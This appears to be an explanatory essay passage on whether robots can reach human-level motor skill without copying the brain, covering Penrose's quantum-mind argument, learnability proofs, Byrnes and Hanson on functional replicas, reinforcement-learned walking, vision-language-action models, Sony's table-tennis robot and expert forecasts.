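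The feedback controller will fail if someone pushes the rods too far, if its measurements arrive too late, or if something happens that moving the cart can't correct. A pendulum also keeps obeying the same equations, whereas Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with systems that keep behaving in new ways, such as a kitchen with a toddler in it. The pendulum therefore doesn't prove that a machine could cope with the kitchen, but it does show that a machine doesn't always need accurate long-range prediction to act well. People can't predict that accurately either. A parent carrying a hot pan doesn't know where the toddler will run, so she keeps looking.

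The objection may be stronger for language, which Landgrebe and Smith discuss at length, because a speaker can't correct a bad reply a hundredth of a second later. Yet Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably replies appropriately in conversation, though he denies that it understands its replies.

### Quantum processes in neurons

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose made a more radical claim, that the physics of the brain is not computable. Roli and colleagues cite the book to support their view that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. Penrose starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic, if it is powerful enough, leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so no set of rules can capture their understanding. He concludes that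 something in the brain must go beyond computation. Since known physics appears to be computable, he looks for the missing process in physics that nobody has yet worked out.

He proposes that it occurs when a quantum superposition, in which a particle is in effect in two places at once, collapses into a single definite state. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside neurons. In their joint theory, a superposition lasts for roughly

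*t* = ħ / *E*

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two positions. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, a time that Penrose and Hameroff link to brain rhythms, *E* is about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. The superposition has to last that long without disturbance.

Max Tegmark (2000) estimated that jostling by water molecules and charged particles would destroy a superposition in a microtubule in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, 250 billion times too soon for the theory to work. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002) answered that Tegmark had assumed a much wider separation between the superposed states than the theory requires. Their corrected estimate was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short, but they suggested that ordered water and layers of charge around the microtubule might protect the superposition for 10 to 100 milliseconds.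 No experiment has shown a superposition lasting that long in the microtubules of a living neuron.

Even if the brain did use quantum computation, that wouldn't establish Penrose's main claim. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. The case for physics beyond computation therefore depends on the argument from Gödel's theorem. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if they know that the rules it is built from are consistent. If a very complicated set of rules describes a mathematician's own thinking, she may have no way of knowing that those rules are consistent. Penrose has defended the argument at length, but most logicians reject it.

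Penrose's argument also fits movement poorly, because it links non-computable processes to conscious understanding. In *The Emperor's New Mind*, he suggests that the brain's unconscious activity may well be algorithmic, and he discusses the cerebellum, which helps to control practised movements apparently without awareness. A defender could reply that people need consciousness to learn a movement or choose between two, and that Ian Waterman could walk only by concentrating. But in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose accepts, as Chalmers does, that someone might build an intelligent device that isn't a computer, so new physics in the brain wouldn't rule out a skilled robot.

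### Whether a machine could learn the skill

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that training a machine on data cannot, in practice, produce human-like thought. They don't claim that human thought is impossible to compute. If their proof is right, the many roboticists who rely on learning from examples can't succeed by that method.

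The proof imagines an engineer with ideal tools. She can collect examples of situations paired with suitable behaviour, and must produce a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour in new situations. The program only has to beat chance by a meaningful margin. She must also find it in a reasonable time, meaning one that doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. Van Rooij and colleagues show that any method that could always do this could also be used to solve NP-complete problems quickly, which nearly all computer scientists believe is impossible.

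The word "always" causes a problem for the proof. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the informal argument is about the situations people face and how they behave, but the proof in the appendix covers any set of examples that a computer could generate in a reasonable time, including sets designed to hide their pattern, as in a secret code. Even if no method can learn every such set, one may still be able to learn human behaviour.

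Suppose a robot can detect ten yes-or-no features of an object and must use them to decide whether to grip it firmly. There are 1,024 combinations of features and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for responding to them, or about 10³⁰⁸. If every rule is equally likely, learning the right answer for 1,000 combinations gives the robot no information about the other 24.

Real grips follow the laws of mechanics. To hold an object of mass *m* between two fingertips, each has to press with a force of at least

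*F* = *mg* / 2μ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ describes the friction. A glass of 0.3 kilograms with a μ of 0.5 needs about 3 newtons from each fingertip, and a glass twice as heavy needs twice the force. A robot that already expects force to rise in proportion to weight has just one number left to learn for each surface, and a few lifts may be enough. Soap, soft sponges and loose sleeves are harder to describe, but they aren't arbitrary either.

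Machine-learning researchers call such built-in expectations inductive biases. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to account for the biases of particular learning systems and define "human-like" precisely. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nothing shows that human-level AI is inevitable.

Even if the argument were repaired, it would not rule out other ways to build the machine, such as copying a brain or designing a controller by hand. Babies also learn to grasp in their first year, so a system with the right starting point can learn from limited experience. This is the head start Moravec described, but engineers can study babies, so they don't have to start from nothing.

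### Simulated arms and real ones

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. He argued that, likewise, a computer that simulates understanding doesn't understand anything. Rapaport thinks this is wrong for processes that consist of handling information, because emulating such a process can amount to carrying it out. For example, a calculator that imitates a person adding 2 and 3 actually adds them.

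A computer that simulates arithmetic really does arithmetic, but one that simulates rain makes nothing wet. Philosophers still disagree about which of these cases understanding resembles. Whether a computer produces real movement depends on what it is connected to. The virtual worm that crawls towards food and the virtual fly that walks move nothing outside the computer, so Searle's point that a simulation is not the real thing applies to them.

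A program that runs a robot arm is different because its output sets the current in a motor. Holding a 0.3-kilogram cup half a metre from the shoulder takes a torque of about 1.5 newton-metres, in addition to the torque needed to hold up the arm itself. If the program sets the right current, a suitable motor supplies that torque and the cup stays up. The same program could control either a simulated arm or a real one.

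Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot that could walk about and hammer nails. Searle replied that the robot still wouldn't understand anything, but he didn't deny that it could hammer the nails.

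## Reaching human-level movement without copying the brain

A robot that hammers nails has to aim the hammer and control the swing, but it doesn't have to do this the way a person does. If a machine can use a substitute for whatever an undiscovered brain mechanism does, that mechanism can't stop it from matching people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson give reasons to expect the substitute to be simpler than the original. Engineers test the idea whenever they train a robot to move without a model of the brain.

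### Why a function may be simpler than its mechanism

Byrnes expects the brain to do some useful things in ways that nobody will ever work out in practice. A circuit might rely on mechanical stress in cell membranes, or on 492 components whose interactions don't reduce to anything simpler. He still thinks people can build a system with human abilities, because they can find out what a useful circuit does and write ordinary code that does the same thing. His example is the circuit that drives a crab's stomach. Its workings are very complicated, but its job is to produce a rhythm, which he could program in one line.

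He concludes that understanding human intelligence well enough to build it should be easier than understanding the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation. The worm's nervous system does whatever has helped worms survive, and nobody has a list of those things. A molecule that one of its neurons releases could be waste, or it could help the worm in a situation that comes up once in several generations. Anyone who wants to understand the full design has to find out which, but this isn't necessary for building a machine that only flees from predators.

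Hanson made a related argument in 2011 in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Something that processes signals, such as an ear, has far more physical details than signals. To work reliably, it has to keep the rest of those details from disturbing the signals, so a copy needs to reproduce only the signals and the relations between them. Hanson pointed to the artificial ears that 200,000 people then had, which performed most of an ear's practical functions without simulating its tissue.

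Hanson was replying to the writer Tim Lee, who had argued that nobody could copy a brain in software. Lee said engineers can copy a computer because its specification lists the details that matter. A brain has no specification, so a copy would leave something out, and the errors would build up as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson answered that natural selection had shaped brains to process signals, while nothing had shaped the weather for any purpose. Lee then gave the example of protein folding, which many people believed computers could never handle, although biologists knew a great deal about proteins. That example is weaker now, because in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins by learning from known structures, without simulating the folding. Futurismic's *Why uploading your brain probably won't happen* (2011), which reported the exchange, thought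 that only success or failure would settle the question.

A reader of Overcoming Bias offered a better counterexample. Adrian Thompson had used artificial evolution to configure a computer chip, and the resulting circuit depended on stray electrical effects that a circuit diagram leaves out. Evolution may have used similar effects in the brain. This is a serious problem for Hanson, because his emulation needs a good model of how each type of cell processes signals, and the modellers might leave out a signal they don't know about. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, because Thompson's circuit had to distinguish a high tone from a low one, and a short program can do that without stray effects.

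### Applying the argument to movement

Motor control fits the argument well in one respect, because the nervous system moves the body through its motor neurons. Zhang and Deng put their number at around 100,000, or roughly one for every billion synapses in the brain. An undiscovered brain process, however strange, can move a limb only by changing when these neurons fire. A robot has far fewer than 100,000 motors to control.

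Having few outputs doesn't guarantee a simple relation between inputs and outputs, though. A secret code can turn one short message into another by a rule that nobody could guess. Byrnes expects useful behaviour to follow simpler rules because it works by exploiting regularities in the world. That seems reasonable for gripping and balancing, where the regularities are mostly mechanical. He is less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, where he thinks evolution stored many instincts. He imagines an instinct that helps in 500 situations and does harm in another 499, and whose computation has no neat description. Movement probably relies on the brainstem more than conversation does, so Byrnes's argument is weaker for movement than for the abilities he mainly has in mind.

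Hanson's evidence is also weaker for movement. He notes that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs, which suggests that the brain tolerates much interference. But someone who has had three drinks may talk sensibly and still walk unsteadily. A copy of the motor system might therefore need to be more accurate than a copy of the rest of the brain.

Both arguments also depend on people being able to work out what a circuit is for. Machine learning partly removes this requirement. If engineers can score a movement, or collect examples of it, they can train a network to produce it without specifying how.

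### Teaching a robot to walk in simulation

Roboticists used to coordinate each part of a movement with hand-written equations, which might model a leg as an upside-down pendulum. Quanta Magazine reports that many now train a neural network instead, using large numbers of simulations of the robot. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score.

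Engineers begin with a virtual robot that has the same dimensions, weights and motors as the real one. Many times a second, the network receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt of the body and the direction in which the robot should walk. It responds with a target angle for each joint. A fixed controller called a servo then works out how hard the motor should turn:

torque = *K* · (target angle − actual angle) − *D* · (speed of the joint)

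The term with *K* acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the term with *D* acts like a brake. If a stationary knee is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target and *K* is 100 newton-metres per radian, the motor applies 10 newton-metres.

At first the network's settings are random and the robot falls over. The engineers award points at each moment, perhaps for moving at the requested speed, and deduct points for wasted energy or jerky steps. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the points at successive moments, training aims to maximise

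*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is slightly less than 1, so later points count a little less. The training program tries small variations in the robot's actions. If a variation leads to a higher total than expected, the program adjusts the network to make it more likely, and if the total is lower, less likely. A fall costs the robot every point it would have earned afterwards. The network therefore learns to put a foot out early, before the body has tipped too far to save.

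This takes an enormous amount of practice, which simulation can provide quickly. Together, 4,000 virtual robots walking at normal speed gain about five and a half months of experience every hour.

No simulation matches the real robot exactly. Zhang and Deng explain that engineers may vary the friction, delays and motor strength from one attempt to the next. The network can't rely on any one set of values, so it has to infer the current ones from how the robot's joints respond. The engineers then load the finished network onto the real robot. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning before, but robots with conventional motors broke whenever the policy made a mistake. His group developed electric motors that yield under impact, so robots that used them could survive the errors.

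This procedure doesn't require a theory of the cerebellum or the spinal cord. If compensating for a delay earns more points, the network can learn to compensate without anyone knowing how people do it. The engineers may not know how the network does it either. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics recalls that Gill Pratt, who ran a major robotics contest for the US defence research agency DARPA, worried that AI would make robots run before anyone understood running. Pratt says he thought this was possible but didn't worry about it. Russ Tedrake compares the field to research on electricity in Volta's day, when people stuck electrodes in frogs and had no equations for what they saw.

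Walking suits this method because progress is easy to score and a hard foot on a hard floor is fairly easy to simulate. Wet sponges and crumpled shirts are much harder to simulate, and it isn't obvious how to score a kitchen's tidiness. Robots that do housework therefore learn largely from examples.

### Turning images and words into movement

Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a kind of neural network that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It starts as a model trained on many images and texts, so it can already recognise a cup and connect "I'm thirsty" with fetching a drink. Engineers then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Each recording pairs the instruction, the camera images and the robot's joint positions with what the operator did next.

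Suppose someone tells the trained robot to put a cup in the sink. The robot's model divides the camera image into patches and the sentence into parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The model's layers repeatedly combine these lists, so that the word "cup" becomes associated with the patches that show the cup. The last part of the model, called the action head, turns the result into movement.

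Zhang and Deng describe two common designs for the action head. In one, the model selects each movement from a fixed set, as a language model selects words. If each joint's range is divided into 256 steps, a joint that turns through 180 degrees moves 0.7 degrees at a time, which shifts the end of a 70-centimetre arm by about 9 millimetres. The other design produces exact numbers, but a simple version can average conflicting examples. If half the operators reached to the left of a teapot and half to the right, the robot may reach straight into it. Newer versions avoid this by starting with a random movement and refining it repeatedly until it resembles one in the examples.

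The model is too slow to compute every small movement as it happens, so it plans between half a second and two seconds of movement at a time. The servos carry out one plan while the model computes the next. If someone moves the cup during that time, the hand continues towards where the cup was. Successive plans may also conflict, which can make the arm jerk. Engineers reduce this by averaging the plans where they overlap, or by making the new plan continue from the movements the robot is already set to make.

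The models can also learn from spoken instructions. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says his team first taught its robots by remote control. Once a robot was competent enough, people could improve it by standing beside it and telling it which step to do next, such as picking up the cup.

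### A virtual rat compared with real ones

A network that learns to move without any model of the brain may still come to work like a brain in some ways. To investigate this, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, used six cameras to film rats moving freely in an arena. They recorded neurons in either motor cortex or a part of the basal ganglia that helps control movement, and used software to track 23 points on each rat's body.

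The team then built a virtual rat with 38 motors at its joints and trained a network to control it, using 847 five-second clips of the real animals. Fifty times a second, the network received the current state of the virtual body and the real rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds. It had to find the torques that would make the virtual rat move the same way. This calculation is called inverse dynamics. A forward model does the reverse, predicting the movement from the command.

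The virtual rat could also copy movements it hadn't practised, including walking, grooming and rearing up on its hind legs. The researchers ran it on all 607 hours of their recordings. It slowly drifted from the real rat's position, and they reset it when it strayed too far.

They then used the network's activity to predict how the rat's neurons fired during the same movements. It predicted the firing better than any measured feature of the rat's movement, such as joint angles or forces. Networks trained as forward models did less well. When the researchers changed the virtual body's mass, to as little as half or as much as twice the original, the network often copied the rat less accurately, and many versions also predicted the neurons less well. The resemblance between the network's activity and the rat's seems to depend partly on learning to control a body like a rat's.

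In an *Author Correction* (2025), the team reported that a software fault had made them discard usable recordings. The corrected analysis includes 2,654 neurons from the basal ganglia and 1,177 from motor cortex, about 80 per cent more in total than the original, and the conclusions are the same.

The study supports Byrnes's view, because an artificial network produced ratlike movement without dopamine, astrocytes or a Purkinje cell's timer. But real rats supplied the next moment of every movement, so the network never had to choose where to go or what to do there. It also controlled the joints directly, without muscles, which other researchers have begun to add. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes a whole-body model of a mouse with muscles in its forelimbs, and *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* compares simulated muscle activity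 with recordings from real muscles.

The similarity in activity is also weak evidence about how the rat's brain works. Aldarondo and colleagues point out that some combination of measured features should predict the neurons' activity as well as their network does. Two systems that solve the same mechanical problem may have similar activity even if their mechanisms differ.

### Table tennis, races and kitchens

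Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, is the strongest example so far of a machine matching human experts at a fast physical skill. According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, Ace has an arm with eight joints and a control system based on reinforcement learning. Nine cameras around the table track the ball. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* says the project extended reinforcement learning from virtual to physical sport.

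In April 2025, Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. It lost both its matches against professionals, although it took one game. That December it won one of two matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals under official competition rules between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world. The *Nature* paper on Ace covers only the April 2025 matches, so the best results come from the company's own account.

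Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) counts the nine cameras among the robot's "non-human attributes". A human player sees the ball from one end of the table and has to anticipate much of what happens to it. The cameras make Ace's task easier, which is fair for a functional replica, but Ace would lose this advantage anywhere they weren't installed, such as a stranger's garage.

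In 2023 a racing drone called Swift, which carried all its sensors on board, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. It had also learned its policy in simulation. Its makers knew the course in advance, much as Honor's half-marathon robot ran on a road. Such tasks allow very little time, but they also vary very little, so engineers can prepare a machine for almost everything that will happen.

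Homes vary much more. Levine says his company's robots can fold laundry, and that one will go into a new home and "try to clean up the kitchen". He calls this the very beginning of what he hopes to do. On Holson's household tasks, the company's robots needed demonstrations beforehand and still failed about half the time. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* says robots are still far from human level even on fairly simple tasks. It adds that they struggle with jobs that have many parts, while people can spend hours painting a room or putting a bed together.

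Small errors may explain much of this difficulty. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each step right 97 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruins the chore, the robot succeeds only 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time. The robot could instead learn to notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs four out of five, only 0.6 per cent of steps remain wrong, and it completes the chore 89 per cent of the time. Levine considers this ability essential because he wants a robot that can look after a household for six months or a year from one set of instructions.

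### Stairs, doors and the control of force

In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked Hurst and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst said, "Not reliably." Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved. Even so, the robots can probably manage particular staircases and doorways.

Contact is a large part of the problem. A door resists being moved, and its handle has to follow an arc that depends on where the hinges are. The MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal thinks robots must control force to do tasks like this at human speed. Most learned policies in household robots choose only positions. The servo supplies the force needed to reach them, pushing harder the further the hand is from its target. As Zhang and Deng explain, the servo can't distinguish an obstacle from something the robot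 is supposed to touch.

Engineers have known how to control force for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target. When the hand is at rest, the force is

*F* = *k* · (distance from the target)

where *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Suppose a robot is writing on a whiteboard that is one centimetre closer than it expected. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it presses on the marker with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object, and crushes the tip. With a stiffness of 200, it presses with 2 newtons. Kuindersma would make the spring soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface, so that the pen presses gently and still draws accurate letters.

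The older methods require detailed knowledge of the robot, its surroundings and the task, so they work well in factories but are hard to apply elsewhere. Motors like Kim's make force control easier because their current is roughly proportional to the force, so the motor also serves as a force sensor. In a conventional industrial arm, gearbox friction hides much of that information.

Without good control of force, a robot can avoid damage by moving slowly. If a hand of mass *m* moving at speed *v* hits something that resists like a spring of stiffness *k*, the energy of the hand goes into compressing the spring, and the greatest force is

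*F* = *v* · √(*k* · *m*)

For a 2-kilogram hand and a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, the contact force is 10 newtons at 10 centimetres a second and 100 newtons at 1 metre a second. An egg would probably survive the slower touch but not the faster one. This helps explain why Boston Dynamics' Atlas dances fluently but handles car parts very slowly.

Kuindersma says that not every useful task requires force control. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, was surprised by how much her models could do just by moving between positions. But both expect that a robot with all-purpose dexterity will need to do more than move between positions.

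Robots that attempt many tasks also react slowly. Zhang and Deng picture a girl catching a flying toy, whereas a robot is still working out the toy's shape and position when it lands. Machines in general aren't too slow to catch a toy, since Ace returns spinning balls from professionals, but the robots that react quickly have specialised in one task. Nobody has yet combined quick reactions with a wide range of tasks at anything like a human level.

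### Five explanations of the gap

Researchers disagree about why general-purpose robots are still so far behind humans. The main explanations imply different outcomes as data and sensors improve.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Too little data | Robots with the same sensors and the same kind of program do steadily better in unfamiliar homes as they learn from more recordings |
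| Poor control of force | Policies that choose force as well as position get much faster at tasks involving contact, but little better at other tasks |
| Poor sense of touch | Better sensors help most in bags, pockets and other places that cameras can't see |
| Wrong learning method | More data and better sensors bring smaller and smaller gains, until a new method does better with the same robot and recordings |
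| A blocking mechanism | Some failures persist on every kind of robot, whatever its data, sensors or learning method |

Tedrake favours large-scale data collection and large pretrained models. Physical Intelligence's results partly support him, since its robots did far worse without their training on other tasks. Zhang and Deng reply that scale alone can't explain the gap. Policies trained on over a million recordings still fail at tasks that a child can do after only seven years of experience.

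That comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Holson says a typical recording lasts 10 to 30 seconds. Even at 30 seconds each, a million recordings total only about 8,300 hours. A seven-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 31,000 hours of experience, all in the same body, with a sense of touch and the chance to learn from her own mistakes. Robots may therefore still have too little data, especially of the right kind.

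The problems of data, force and touch are also linked, because video doesn't record how hard a hand presses. Parada says that even an internet's worth of position data would very likely not be enough. According to Zhang and Deng, no type of touch sensor matches human skin in resolution, speed and force measurement all at once. Policies that use touch have little data to learn from, and often run too slowly to make good use of touch signals.

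Zhang and Deng blame the gap in motor skill on the design of robots. They argue that people keep learning throughout life, while a robot's policy normally stops learning once the robot starts work. As a hypothesis for others to test, they propose adding a fast predictor, modelled on the cerebellum, that would adjust within minutes to a new tool or a heavy door. Brooks suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of rule. Most policies turn current sensor readings into an immediate action, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

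Researchers could easily mistake a robot's lack of an undiscovered brain mechanism for a fault in its learning method. If the brain had an unknown way of adjusting to a heavy door, and robots had nothing equivalent, more data would help less than researchers hoped until someone invented another way to adjust. The brain's mechanism would have been real and important, but it wouldn't have stopped machines from matching human skill.

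Operators' success with remote-controlled robots suggests that the human brain has something the robot's program lacks, but this could be experience, a better way of learning or an undiscovered process. The robots' failures are also weak evidence for an undiscovered mechanism that stops machines from matching human skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that robots were 99 per cent likely to have trouble with stairs in 2026 if such a mechanism exists and 90 per cent likely if it doesn't. Their trouble would then raise the odds that it exists by a factor of only 1.1. Failures would be stronger evidence if they persisted after the ordinary explanations had become implausible.

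### How long experts think it will take

Levine told Patel in 2025 that his median estimate was five years until a robot could run a household entirely by itself. He thinks researchers know roughly what the components are and don't need profoundly different ideas, but that they still have to combine the ideas they have, which he says can be just as hard as inventing new ones.

Patel objected that self-driving cars had impressive demonstrations soon after Google began its project in 2009 but took more than ten years to reach the public. Levine replied that machines in 2009 were bad at perceiving scenes they hadn't been prepared for, while today's models can guess what will happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. A household robot can also learn from its mistakes more safely than a car can. Similarly, a parent might let a child wash the dishes alone, because a broken plate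 costs little, but wouldn't let a child learn to drive that way.

Brooks considers it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. Scientific American quotes him as saying in September 2025 that even minimally dexterous humanoids won't be profitable to use for more than ten years. That March, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had told journalists that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

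Levine and Brooks disagree partly because they have different targets in mind. Levine means a robot that keeps house, which could work slowly and leave some jobs to people. Brooks is addressing the claim that humanoids will replace people at any manual task, at human speed. But they can't both be right about the next decade if a robot housekeeper has to be a product people pay for. In the same essay, Brooks cited Holson's household tasks as examples of what robot hands couldn't do, and Physical Intelligence's robots soon managed most of them. That is a reason to discount Brooks's pessimism somewhat, though a robot that succeeds half the time doesn't show that human-level dexterity is near.

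All three have money at stake. Levine's company is trying to build the general-purpose robot models he predicts, Nvidia sells the chips that robot makers use, and Brooks's company sells a rival kind of robot.

Frank Park, who wrote the textbook *Modern Robotics*, rejects the method rather than the goal. He told Quanta Magazine that the design of vision-language-action models is "just all wrong" and the approach "doomed to fail". He wants researchers to start again with systems that can learn about force and acceleration at the most basic level. If he is right, Levine's forecast is probably too early, because the field would have to replace the models it depends on.

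None of these forecasts relies on an undiscovered mechanism in the brain. In 2001 Brooks suggested that living things might contain something nobody had imagined, but his case against today's humanoids is about touch, data and the danger of falls. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but he thinks they will have wheels instead of feet, and that many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups for hands and extra cameras to watch the floor.
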